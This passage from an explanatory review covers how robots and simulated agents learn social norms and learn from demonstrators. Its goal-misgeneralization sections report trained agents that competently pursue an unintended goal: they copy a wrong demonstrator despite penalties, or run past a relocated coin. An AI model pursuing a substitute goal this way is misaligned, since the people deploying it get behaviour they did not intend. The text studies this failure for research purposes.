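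Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn this way. The agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples and have to keep a river clean so that the apples grow back. One possible rule forbids entering somebody else's territory to get apples. Another requires cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

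Each agent assumes that the others know the same rules and mostly follow them. The assumption is wrong if the others are still learning, but it means the agent doesn't have to estimate what each of them believes and can combine evidence from different individuals. Inverse reinforcement learning would explain each agent's behaviour by its own preferences, whereas a shared rule can explain why agents with different preferences all refrain from the same action.

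To judge how likely an action is under a rule, the learner plans as the other agent would if the rule were in force. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the reward that the agent can expect after taking it, less a cost for breaking rules. An agent that walks past ripe apples on somebody else's land is giving up reward, which is unlikely without a rule and likely with one. The learner then updates each rule separately:

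new P(rule) ∝ P(observed actions | rule) × old P(rule)

The researchers gave it 68 candidate rules. Considering every combination would have meant comparing about 3 × 10²⁰ sets.

In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps while they followed five of the candidate rules. On average, it became at least 95 per cent sure of 83 per cent of these five rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it was sure of were real. It would typically have adopted about 13 rules, of which four were real. The proportion of real rules fell as the learner watched for longer, from 47 per cent after 75 steps to 32 per cent after 300.

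Oldenburg and Tan point out that earlier methods without explicit rules needed millions of steps. But their own learner had the help of a full view of the environment, a model of how it worked and a list of candidate rules that included the right ones. Engineers can write such a list for a corridor, but a hospital probably has rules they would not think of.

Some errors came from overlapping candidate rules, such as those with different pollution thresholds. The learner also missed a real duty that required farmers to pay cleaners in apples, because the farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. Its average confidence in that rule was only 40 per cent at the end. It could not distinguish an agent that tried and failed to comply from one that had no duty.

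Rules could also arise among the learners themselves. Three learners that started without any rules and watched only each other came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. Robots that learn from other robots in the same building could similarly develop rules that none of the people there follow.

### An obstacle that looks like a rule

One of the false rules was a ban on moving while more than 55 per cent of the river was dirty. No agent ever moved in those conditions, but only because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call this an accidentally fulfilled prohibition.

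A robot in a corridor could make the same mistake. Suppose there is a third explanation for the four passes on the right, a trolley parked on the left, out of the robot's sight. If the trolley makes each person keep right with a probability of 95 per cent, it explains the passes exactly as well as the rule does. The table starts with all three explanations equally likely.

| Explanation | At the start | After four passes on the right | After the robot sees that the left side was clear |
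|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-right rule | 33% | 48% | 93% |
| Trolley on the left | 33% | 48% | 0% |
| Neither | 33% | 4% | 7% |

More passes in the same corridor would not help, because both explanations predict them equally well. The robot has to check the left side or watch people in an open corridor. If it finds a trolley, the passes are no longer evidence about a rule, since people would have kept right either way. The rule may still exist, but its probability should return to what it was before the robot saw the passes. In a simulator, engineers can remove the trolley and run the scene again.

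People who keep right even when no trolley is in the way may do so only because others do, without thinking that anyone ought to. The difference matters when the robot has a reason to cross over, for example to get around a child. Crossing may make somebody step aside, and it may also cause offence if keeping right is a norm rather than just a convention. A robot that mistakes common practice for an obligation may not cross at all.

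*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* suggested disapproval as a way to tell norms from preferences, and people do seem to use it. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) describes an online experiment about a restaurant customer, Bailey, who leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it. Participants thought a tray-return norm less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if another customer asked Bailey to return it. A second story, about littering, gave the same pattern. Models that allowed for both norms and personal wishes matched participants' judgements better than models with only one. But many participants were already sure of the norm before seeing anyone act, so the experiment is a weak test of how people learn an unfamiliar one.

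The absence of disapproval is much weaker evidence than disapproval. Suppose a robot assigns a 20 per cent probability to a group having a norm against keeping left. If the norm exists, 30 per cent of people who keep left receive a complaint, and if it doesn't, 2 per cent do. One complaint raises the probability to about 79 per cent. If somebody keeps left and nobody complains, it falls only to about 15 per cent.

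### Learning from disapproval and reprimands

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn from each other's disapproval. Each agent has a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The classifier learns from every occasion on which one agent could have punished another, even if that classifier's agent was elsewhere. An agent earns a little extra reward for punishing what its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else.

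In one game, agents planted and ate berries of three colours. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by concentrating on one. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and all of them gained more from eating than from planting. Agents with the classifier were more likely than ordinary learners to converge on a single colour, and they earned more reward in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. But they tended to reinforce whatever pattern appeared first, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred.

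A second game, about cleaning up pollution, revealed two difficulties that a robot would also face. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with access to every punishment, and a robot sees only what happens nearby. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a while, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then collapsed. One explanation they suggest is that once a forbidden behaviour disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of its punishment and stops recognising it as forbidden.

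Vinitsky and colleagues propose that cars could share a record of who honked at whom and use it to adapt to the driving customs of different cities. Their method would count it as approval whenever a driver could have honked but didn't. People put up with a lot of bad driving without honking, so the record could make rude behaviour look acceptable. People also honk to warn each other, which the method could mistake for disapproval. The experiments do not test either problem, because the agents created their own norms rather than joining a group of people who already had some.

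Spoken reprimands are less ambiguous. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) had a two-armed robot called Baxter clear a table. When it tried to throw away a red object, a person said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The system recorded that it must not throw away that object, that the object belonged to the speaker, and that a general rule forbade throwing away the speaker's property. It then correctly predicted that the other red objects had the same owner and left them alone.

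The system can also reason in the opposite direction. If it already knows that it must not throw away people's belongings, and somebody stops it from throwing away a mug, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability that the mug belongs to someone.

In simulation, three people owned five blocks each, another five blocks had no owner, and the system had to learn from corrections which ones it was allowed to collect or throw away. It made 6.3 mistakes on average in each task. A system that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away. The physical robot appeared only in a video demonstration, where it refused when a second person told it to throw away the first person's object. It obeyed once the second person claimed to own the object, and presumably would have done so even if the claim were false.

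The learner in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* watches agents shop in a simulated supermarket and infers norms without any signs of disapproval. If it has seen only one action in a given position, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted and everything else as forbidden. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it treated a single action as obligatory in 278 of the 349 positions where it had a choice. It then completed the task nearly every time from the start of practice and broke no norms, while an ordinary learner needed well over 1,000 episodes to become reliable.

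This caution leads the learner to treat common practice as obligation. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action it considers obligatory may just be the best one available, such as the shortest way to the baskets. In the corridor with the hidden trolley, it would conclude that everyone must keep right. It also has no guidance in positions that no demonstrator visited. It could not end up in one during the tests, because every action had its intended effect, but people can bump a real robot into one.

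A more direct approach is to ask people. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, describes an algorithm that learns from survey answers about what is allowed in scenes such as a library. It represents its confidence in each norm as an interval, whose centre shows how strongly the evidence supports the norm. A wider interval means there is less evidence. A robot with no evidence about talking in libraries starts with an interval from 0 to 1, while a robot that has received many evenly split answers has a narrow interval around 0.5. A single probability would be 50 per cent for both robots, although only the first is likely to learn much by asking another person.

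### Steering a trained robot towards a chosen rule

Once engineers know the local rule, they still have to get a trained robot to follow it without making it worse at avoiding people. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, do this with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random numbers, called noise, into an action over several steps. Different noise can lead to different actions in the same situation, such as passing somebody on the left or on the right. The researchers leave this network unchanged and train a second one to choose the noise, so the robot can take only actions that the original policy could produce.

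The original diffusion policy was trained to imitate the successful episodes of three robots, each trained separately by reinforcement learning from a different random start. This was meant to give the policy a wide range of actions.

The researchers imposed the local rule through a penalty. The robot earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.25 for each breach of the rule in force. One rule was to pass pedestrians on the left, another was to pass them on the right, and a third was to stay within 2.5 metres of the centre line. The five simulated pedestrians moved according to ORCA, which has no preferred side, so the robot could not have learned either passing rule by watching them.

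"Left" and "right" in these rules also mean left and right on a map of the corridor. The left side of the map is on a person's left when they walk up the map, but on their right when they walk down it. A robot that kept to the left side of the map in both directions would therefore keep to its own left going up and its own right coming back down. A human keep-left convention depends on which way each person is facing.

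After 5,000 practice episodes, the steered robot followed each rule in the example paths the researchers show, whereas the original policy had ignored the rules. In these corridor tests, the steered robot's success rate hardly fell at any point in training, and it took no longer to reach its goal than before. Two of the three alternative methods became markedly worse at reaching the goal for at least part of training. The paper presents these results mainly as graphs and gives no figure for how often the robot complied.

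The researchers repeated the two passing rules on a physical robot that drove around an empty space while a computer simulated the pedestrians. After 500 episodes, the robot again followed both rules in the examples shown and had largely kept its success rate. The third alternative, which adds limited corrections to the original policy's actions, earned more reward in this test but reached the goal less often under the keep-left rule. Nagahisa and colleagues suggest that the physical robot's lower top speed gave the diffusion policy fewer distinct actions to choose from. They have not yet tried the training among real pedestrians, who would have to tolerate the robot breaking the rules while it learned.

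## Learning from a demonstrator during the task, and following a wrong one

Getting a robot to follow a new rule took hundreds or thousands of practice episodes, and engineers had to know the rule first. People new to a building can learn its rules faster by watching and copying somebody who seems to know the place. Researchers have trained agents in virtual worlds to learn this way within a single episode, with no further training. The best-known of these agents copies an expert very accurately, but it also copies a demonstrator who is wrong.

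### Why a learner may ignore an expert

A learner does not necessarily learn anything from an expert in the same world. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning mostly made no use of the experts around them. To explain why, they describe a world in which an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. If the learner sees an expert open the door, which it would rarely manage by moving at random, but does not reach the goal itself in that episode, it earns no reward.

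A standard way to update the policy is to change its parameters in the direction

Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that would make the learner's action at step t more likely, and Rₜ is the reward it collected afterwards. In this episode every Rₜ is zero, so the sum is zero and the policy does not change, even though the learner has seen the most useful event in the episode.

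To address this problem, Ndousse and colleagues also train the network to predict the next observation from the current one and the learner's own action. To predict that the door will open, the network has to represent something about keys, doors and what the expert is doing, so it can learn from the episode without any reward. The prediction task does not require the learner to copy anyone, and a learner that gets little reward from following another agent can learn to stop.

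The researchers tested this in Goal Cycle, a grid world where agents visit several tiles in a hidden order and lose reward for mistakes. Agents trained with the prediction task and with experts could later adapt to an unfamiliar world by watching the experts there, and they did better in such worlds than agents trained alone or by imitation. When the researchers alternated training with and without experts, the agents also did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

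### A hidden order and an expert who knows it

A DeepMind team moved the task into three dimensions in the preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), later published in a journal as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). "Cultural transmission" here means that an agent picks up knowledge from another agent while both are acting, remembers it and uses it.

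Each episode takes place in a newly generated world with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order, which it is not told. Entering the first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, each correct sphere earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The reverse order is equally good, so with n spheres the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five.

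In most training episodes the world also contains an expert, a scripted bot that is given the order. The agent observes its own reward and senses its surroundings through 196 simulated laser beams, which return the distance and type of whatever they hit. It does not observe the expert's actions or sensor readings, so it has to work out what to do from the expert's movement. Training used no human demonstrations.

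The order is correct because the game rewards it, and it would still be correct if the expert went another way, so it is not a convention in Lewis's sense. The choice of direction is closer to one, since both directions are equally good, but the agent gains nothing by choosing the same direction as the expert.

### Why the order has to be hidden

The preprint argues that reinforcement learning cannot produce this skill in some simple worlds. The argument applies when the agent can see everything that matters, including the correct order, and the expert's behaviour does not affect the agent's reward. The agent must also store its estimates of future reward in a table, with a separate entry for every combination of situation and action.

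Two situations can be identical except that the expert is heading for the blue sphere in one and the green sphere in the other. If blue is the next correct sphere, going to blue is worth the same in both. The same holds for every other action, so the rewards give the agent no reason to take account of the expert.

The DeepMind task avoids this by hiding the order, so the expert's movements carry information about which sphere will earn a reward. The agent also uses a neural network instead of a table, so what it learns about following in one world can apply to similar situations in another.

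The argument does not apply to the corridor game, where which side the other person takes directly affects the robot's reward. The robot therefore has a reason to watch people even if nothing is hidden from it.

### The ingredients

The researchers named their method MEDAL-ADR after its components. To find out which ones mattered, they removed parts of the method and trained agents on each version from ten random starts.

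| Ingredient | What it does | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeps a running summary of the episode in a recurrent network | The agent scored nothing |
| Expert | Shows a correct order | The agent learned to avoid the spheres altogether |
| Expert dropout | Hides the expert for parts of the episode | The agent followed but did not remember the route |
| Attention loss | Trains the network to estimate where the expert is | The agent scored nothing |
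| Automatic domain randomisation | Makes the worlds harder as the agent improves | The agent did much worse in complex worlds |

With expert dropout, there is a small chance at each step that a visible expert disappears or a hidden one comes back. While the expert is hidden, the agent can earn reward only by continuing the route from memory.

The attention loss is the difference between the expert's true position relative to the agent and the network's estimate of it. The true position is needed only during training. Without this loss, the agent ignored the expert, which matches what Ndousse and colleagues found with ordinary reinforcement learning.

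Automatic domain randomisation adjusts the range from which each feature of the world is drawn, such as its size, the bumpiness of the ground, the density of obstacles and the expert's speed. The ranges start small, widen when the agent is learning well from the expert and narrow when it is not. The researchers compared this with two simpler schedules. Agents trained in the hardest worlds from the start learned very little, and agents trained on a fixed mixture of easy and hard worlds did well only on some tasks.

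### The transmission score

To measure how much an agent gets from the expert, the researchers compare its scores in three conditions. Let A_full be its score when the expert stays for the whole episode, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway through, A_solo its score alone, and E the expert's own score. The transmission score is

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

The table works this out for some invented agents, with an expert that scores 20.

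| Agent | A_full | A_solo | A_half | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the task, with or without help | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Follows imperfectly, remembers most of the route | 18 | 2 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Finds the order without help | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

A score of 0.75 can therefore come from an agent that remembers none of the route or from one that remembers most of it. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and test recall separately. A score of zero is just as ambiguous, because both the least and the most capable agents in the table get it. The transmission score is informative only alongside the agent's ordinary score.

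### Four phases of training

In a small, empty world with four spheres and no automatic randomisation, training went through four phases.

1. The agent learned to move around, but its score barely improved.
2. It learned to follow the expert, and the transmission score rose to about 0.75.
3. It began to remember the route and continue it when the expert was hidden. The transmission score approached 1.
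4. It learned to find the order itself by trying spheres and observing the reward. The transmission score fell back towards zero while the agent's own score continued to rise.

By the end, the agent did better than the expert, which wasted time by going to the centre of each sphere when touching the edge was enough. Agents that trained without an expert never reached this stage. Following the expert apparently gave the agent enough experience of correct routes to learn to search for them.

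Automatic randomisation kept the agent from reaching the fourth phase. In the main experiment, it adjusted the difficulty to hold the transmission score between about 0.75 and 0.85, so the worlds became harder before the agent could learn to manage without the expert. This suited the researchers, who wanted an agent that learns from others, but it also left the finished agent dependent on its demonstrator. In the example they show, the agent could not solve the task alone.

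### Tests with recorded human demonstrators

For the main test, a team member who knew the correct order played each task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded path as the agent's demonstrator. Like a replayed pedestrian, this demonstrator did not respond to the agent, and the two could not collide. In empty worlds with four spheres, larger than any in training, the agent reached a transmission score of 0.85. The score was lower with five spheres.

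An agent that scored nothing alone could get 0.85 either by following the expert perfectly and then earning points at 40 per cent of the expert's rate after the expert left, or by earning 85 per cent of the expert's score in both conditions. The separate recall test shows that memory played a part, because the agent kept scoring well for several periods of 900 steps after the demonstrator left, although its training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps each.

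The agent also tolerated some random movements that the researchers added to a scripted expert's actions. It could still pick out and remember the route when up to 30 per cent of the expert's actions were random, and it could follow the expert at up to 50 per cent.

The researchers wanted to check that the agent was using the expert's information and not just doing better because the expert was present. Since the two directions were equally good, they could compare the agent's direction with the expert's. Experiments on animal imitation use a similar design, in which half the subjects see one solution, half see another, and the experimenters record which one each subject uses. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

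All the human demonstrations came from one person, so the results are limited evidence of how the agent would cope with people in general. It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path through the world. The researchers suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves, because only an agent that remembers the order would then continue correctly.

### What the agent does with a wrong demonstrator

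The preprint also shows an episode in which the bot demonstrates a correct route and then switches to a wrong one, and the agent keeps following the bot. In another episode, the bot demonstrates a wrong route and disappears, and the agent repeats that route alone.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied this behaviour with the same agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They paired it separately with an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an anti-expert that always went to a wrong sphere next. Each pairing ran in 100 generated worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner stayed throughout. The agent kept following the anti-expert, and its score became increasingly negative. This was far worse than acting randomly or doing nothing, which Shah and colleagues say would usually earn 0 or 1.

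Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, white. An anti-expert could visit red, green, white, blue, yellow and then red again, which is wrong at every step in either direction. An agent that follows it through ten spheres earns 1 point for the first and loses 9 for the rest, for a total of −8. It would have earned 10 by following an expert. Because the agent observes its own reward, the first penalty, at the second sphere, already gives it strong evidence that the demonstrator is wrong.

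The transmission score would not reveal this fault, because it measures how much of the demonstrator's behaviour is passed on, whether or not that behaviour is worth copying. If an anti-expert scores −20 and the agent copies it exactly, remembers the route and scores 0 when alone, both fractions in the formula are −20/−20 and the transmission score is a perfect 1.

### Pursuing the wrong goal and breaking down

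Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization. They define it as occurring when a trained system encounters new situations and three conditions hold.

- The system still has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal, which also fitted its behaviour in training.

An agent's behaviour "fits" a goal if an observer could describe the agent as doing well at that goal. The network need not represent the goal or have anything like a desire. The DeepMind agent was meant to visit the spheres in a rewarding order, but when it is paired with an anti-expert, the goal that fits its behaviour is to imitate the demonstrator.

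Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more mathematical definition. They compare how well the agent's path is explained by pursuit of some reward and by a fixed policy with no particular aim. If pursuit of a reward explains the path better but the intended reward is low, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. They suggest calculating how likely a path is under a given reward with the maximum-entropy formula used in inverse reinforcement learning.

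An agent can also fail in new situations by no longer acting sensibly. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the world, where it gained and lost little reward. The agent with the anti-expert scored so badly because it could still steer around obstacles and reach sphere after sphere. In the corridor, a robot that breaks down might stop in the middle and have to be carried away, whereas a robot that has learned to copy the nearest person could follow a confused visitor down the wrong side at full speed.

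Whether the agent meets the first condition is debatable. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if engineers could quickly tune it to do that task well. The agent could move between spheres, but it could not find the order alone, and they do not report trying to tune it to do so. Even without that ability, it could have avoided most of the loss by stopping after the first penalty.

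### Whether the training experience explains the fault

Bhoopchand and colleagues find the behaviour unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. Comparing two simple policies over ten spheres shows why this matters. One follows the demonstrator throughout, and the other follows only until the first penalty.

| Demonstrators | Always follow | Stop after the first penalty |
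|---|---|---|
| Always an expert | 10 | 10 |
| Always an anti-expert | −8 | 0 |
| Nine experts to one anti-expert | 8.2 | 9 |

With perfect experts and no accidents, both policies earn the same, so the reward does not favour either. But if the agent sometimes enters a wrong sphere by accident while following a good expert, it does best to keep following after the penalty, because it would miss the remaining points if it stopped. Training with good experts may therefore have taught the agent to disregard penalties, although nobody has tested this.

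An agent that had learned only to stay close to the demonstrator would have earned nothing while dropout hid the demonstrator. But success during these periods fits the goal of repeating whatever the demonstrator showed just as well as the goal of finding the correct order. The attention loss may also have favoured imitation, because it made the demonstrator's position easy for the network to use. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

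Other experiments support the explanation. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster. Shields give no points, but each one destroys a monster that runs into the agent. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then apples. The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps.

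Monsters are nearly always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. The agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and ended up with fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. Those trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like the agents trained on 200.

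Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this much less common.

But experience that distinguishes the goals is not always enough. The agents in the monster world had the information they needed, since in training they sometimes ate apples and never earned anything for a shield. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner, the agent still tended to head for the corner unless the region was quite large. Training experience determines which goals earn a high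 reward, but the network and the training method influence which of those goals the agent learns.

### Training with demonstrators who are sometimes wrong

As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of demonstrators, including clumsy ones and ones with different aims. The agent should then learn when to rely on a demonstrator and when to explore by itself. In the example above, one anti-expert in ten is enough to make stopping after a penalty the better policy. The CoinRun result also suggests a small share of exceptions can have a large effect, but neither team reports training the DeepMind agent in this way.

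Shah and colleagues warn that designers have to anticipate which kinds of variety training needs. An agent trained with anti-experts that are wrong from the start might still trust one that becomes wrong halfway through. As an alternative, they suggest keeping several policies that all fit the training experience and asking a person when the policies disagree. This doesn't help if every policy has learned to follow the demonstrator, because they will all agree to follow the anti-expert.

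A robot in a corridor also receives no immediate penalty for copying the wrong person. It would have to notice delays, people stepping aside or an occasional complaint, and the absence of these signs is weak evidence that the demonstrator was right. The robot could instead compare several people before copying any of them. This would protect it against one confused visitor, but not against a whole group that behaves differently from the people in training.

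### A world where watching experts did not help

The DeepMind task suits learning from others unusually well, because the agent needs a fact that changes every episode, and the expert knows it. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025; Jaques also worked on the 2020 study with Ndousse) uses a more open-ended world called Multi-Agent Craftax, which resembles the video game Minecraft. Agents gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight monsters, and they earn a point for each of 22 achievements.

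The researchers first trained experts, then trained a new learner in a world with them for 100 million steps. They varied how long the learner could see the experts in each episode and whether its network was also trained on a prediction task based on Ndousse and colleagues' method. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements per episode. The learner's averages, each with a margin of about 1.3, were as follows.

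| Experts visible to the learner | Without the prediction task | With the prediction task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.44 | Not reported |
| For the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The transmission score was −0.056 without the prediction task and −0.010 with it, each with a margin of about 0.08, so neither differs measurably from zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not let agents learn from experts in this world.

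The researchers suggest that the agents were rarely close enough to learn from each other. Each agent sees only an area of seven by nine squares, and the agents tended to drift apart. When the researchers added a reward for staying close, the agents learned to follow each other but completed fewer achievements. Following takes time away from exploring and gathering materials, so it is worthwhile only if what the follower learns outweighs that loss.

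The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learner that never saw the experts scored almost as well as they did. If watching had raised the learner's average to the experts' 15.84, the transmission score would have been only 0.025, well within the margin of error. The experiment could hardly have detected a benefit unless watching made the learner better than the experts. A test earlier in training, or with much better experts, would have left more room for improvement.

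Ye and colleagues also use the score differently. DeepMind used it to compare one finished agent's performance in three conditions, while they use it to compare agents trained in different conditions, so it measures whether watching experts improves training. The achievements require the same skills in every episode, so an agent can learn them over time and does not need a demonstrator to reveal anything new each time. The study also did not test the full DeepMind method. Its results therefore do not contradict the earlier ones, but they do show that putting experts in a world and adding a prediction task is not a general solution.

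The agents did benefit from each other in a simpler way, by using crafting tables that others had built. In a separate experiment with four learners, more than 90 per cent of crafting table uses were of a table that another agent had built. The figure would have been 75 per cent if each agent had built the same number of tables and agents had chosen among them at random. An agent can use a table without having watched anyone build it. In the test with experts, even the learner that could not see the experts could use the tools they left behind.

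### Simple copying that leaves flexible knowledge

In all these experiments, the agent has to discover through reward that watching others is useful. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) instead built copying into their simulated learners and studied what knowledge the learners retained from it. The learners did not try to infer what the expert wanted or believed.

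The world was a ten-by-ten grid with walls and four possible reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. Each learner had 20 episodes of up to 40 moves. An expert was present for the first ten episodes only. The learners copied in one of two ways.

- In decision biasing, the learner mixes its own choice of action with a tendency to move towards the expert: π = (1 − ω)π_own + ω π_towards expert, where ω sets how strongly it follows.
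- In value shaping, the learner adds a bonus to its estimate of how good an action is in a given square whenever it sees the expert take that action there.

Some learners also built a map of where each move led from each square. Between moves, they used the map to imagine further moves and update their estimates. The others learned only from moves they had made. Across 1,000 simulations, all four kinds of copier did better than the best solo learner while the expert was present, but their results differed once it left.

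| Learner | After the expert left |
|---|---|
| Decision biasing, no map | Fell below the solo learner without a map |
| Decision biasing, with a map | Continued to improve and overtook both value-shaping learners |
| Value shaping, no map | Remained stable |
| Value shaping, with a map | Remained stable |

The decision-biasing learner without a map had spent its time near the expert's path and knew little about the rest of the grid. The one with a map had walked much the same paths but could use them to plan new routes. Both copiers' maps resembled the expert's map more closely than a solo learner's did, although the copiers had seen only where the expert went.

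The researchers' tuning may have exaggerated the collapse. They chose the copiers' settings, including how strongly they followed the expert, to maximise reward in the ten episodes with the expert, but tuned the solo learners on all 20. A copier tuned on all 20 episodes might have followed less closely and learned more for itself.

Keßler and colleagues supplied the copying themselves, so their tabular learners did not have to discover it. Their work therefore does not conflict with DeepMind's argument that learning from others cannot arise in a fully observed tabular world, because that argument concerns whether reinforcement learning can discover copying.

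No demonstrator in these simulations was deliberately wrong. In the closest case, the researchers swapped the values of two reward sites after the expert left, so some of what it had shown was out of date. Nearly all the learners performed worse at first, but every learner with a map recovered within the remaining ten episodes. They recovered because they kept updating their estimates from their own rewards, whereas the DeepMind agent's network was fixed after training and its memory held only the current episode. Recovering took more trial and error, which a robot would have to do among people.

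## When people and situations differ from those in training

Unlike Keßler and colleagues' learners, most robots have a fixed policy after training in the simulator, so any difference between the simulator and the real building remains a problem until engineers notice it. The two can differ in the physical setting, the robot's sensing, or people's habits, social conventions and reactions to the robot.

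| What changes | Example | What the robot's sensors could show |
|---|---|---|
| The place | A pavement 1.8 metres wide instead of 3 | The width, directly |
| The sensing | A laser that picks up two legs where the simulator showed one disc | Scans unlike those in training, if a program compares them |
| People's habits | People who wait longer before stepping out | A change in averages, after many encounters |
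| The convention | People keep left instead of right | The side people take, if the robot keeps count |
| The reaction to the robot | People who make way for a person holding the robot, but not for the robot alone | Very little, because the robot never sees the same scene without itself |

A narrower pavement changes which actions are possible. A robot 0.7 metres wide and a person 0.6 metres wide leave 1.7 metres to spare on a three-metre pavement, but only half a metre on one of 1.8 metres. If the robot has learned to keep 0.8 metres between itself and other people, it can't do that on the narrower pavement and has to stop or squeeze past, which it may rarely have practised. But it can measure the width before anybody arrives.

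Changes in people are harder to notice. Someone who keeps left looks like someone who keeps right, and a patient person at a kerb looks like an impatient one, until they move. The robot's sensors may show nothing unusual until it blocks or hits someone. Several things often change at once. The Arena tests, for example, changed both the streets and the pedestrians, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the lower success rates.

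### Seeing legs instead of people

Many small robots sense their surroundings with a laser scanner 10 to 20 centimetres above the ground. At that height, a person's legs appear as two small shapes that move alternately, and the scanner misses the front of the shoes because the beam passes above it. But most simulators represent a person as a single disc.

In *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026) built a simulator in which people have legs and shoes, and used reinforcement learning to train a robot in it. The simulated people did not react to the robot during training, so they could walk into it after it had stopped, as replayed pedestrians can. Vaglio and colleagues therefore deducted 50 points if the robot drove into somebody it could see ahead, but only 3.5 if somebody walked into it from outside its forward view or while it was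 nearly stationary. The robot also earned a reward for stopping when a person was within 1.5 metres in front of it.

They then tested the robot in six layouts it had not trained in, including an S-shaped corridor and a series of rooms, among people who did react to it. For comparison, they trained the same network among disc-shaped people and tested it among people with legs. The table also includes a standard planner that does not learn.

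| Robot | Reached its goal | Drove into a person or obstacle | Ran out of time | Stopped when someone was close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on legs | 95.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 32.4% of the time |
| Trained on discs | 73.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% of the time |
| Standard planner | 77.7% | 0.9% | 20.1% | 64.5% of the time |

The robot trained on discs was the fastest in the comparison, averaging 12.3 seconds on successful runs, and it never ran out of time. But it probably did not recognise pairs of legs as people to stop for, so its speed and lack of timeouts alone make it look better than it was. The standard planner's high score for stopping is also misleading because it partly reflects freezing, since the planner failed to finish a fifth of its runs.

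The change from unaware to reactive people probably helped the robot. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that changing from reactive to unaware people is more dangerous. Vaglio and colleagues do not report testing the finished robot among unaware people in the new layouts, so their study does not show how many collisions people prevented by reacting. They also ran the policy on a real robot indoors among five or six people. They describe it as successful in several experiments but give no counts.

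The policy receives only the robot's last three scans, taken 0.15 seconds apart. These are enough to estimate how somebody is moving, but not to track which side the last ten people passed on. Unless engineers added a longer memory, the robot could not detect that it was in a building where people keep left.

### Which side people take

Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *ACME* that people prefer to walk on the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and on the left in Singapore, Japan and India. They present this as common knowledge, but other researchers have measured the preference in a few places.

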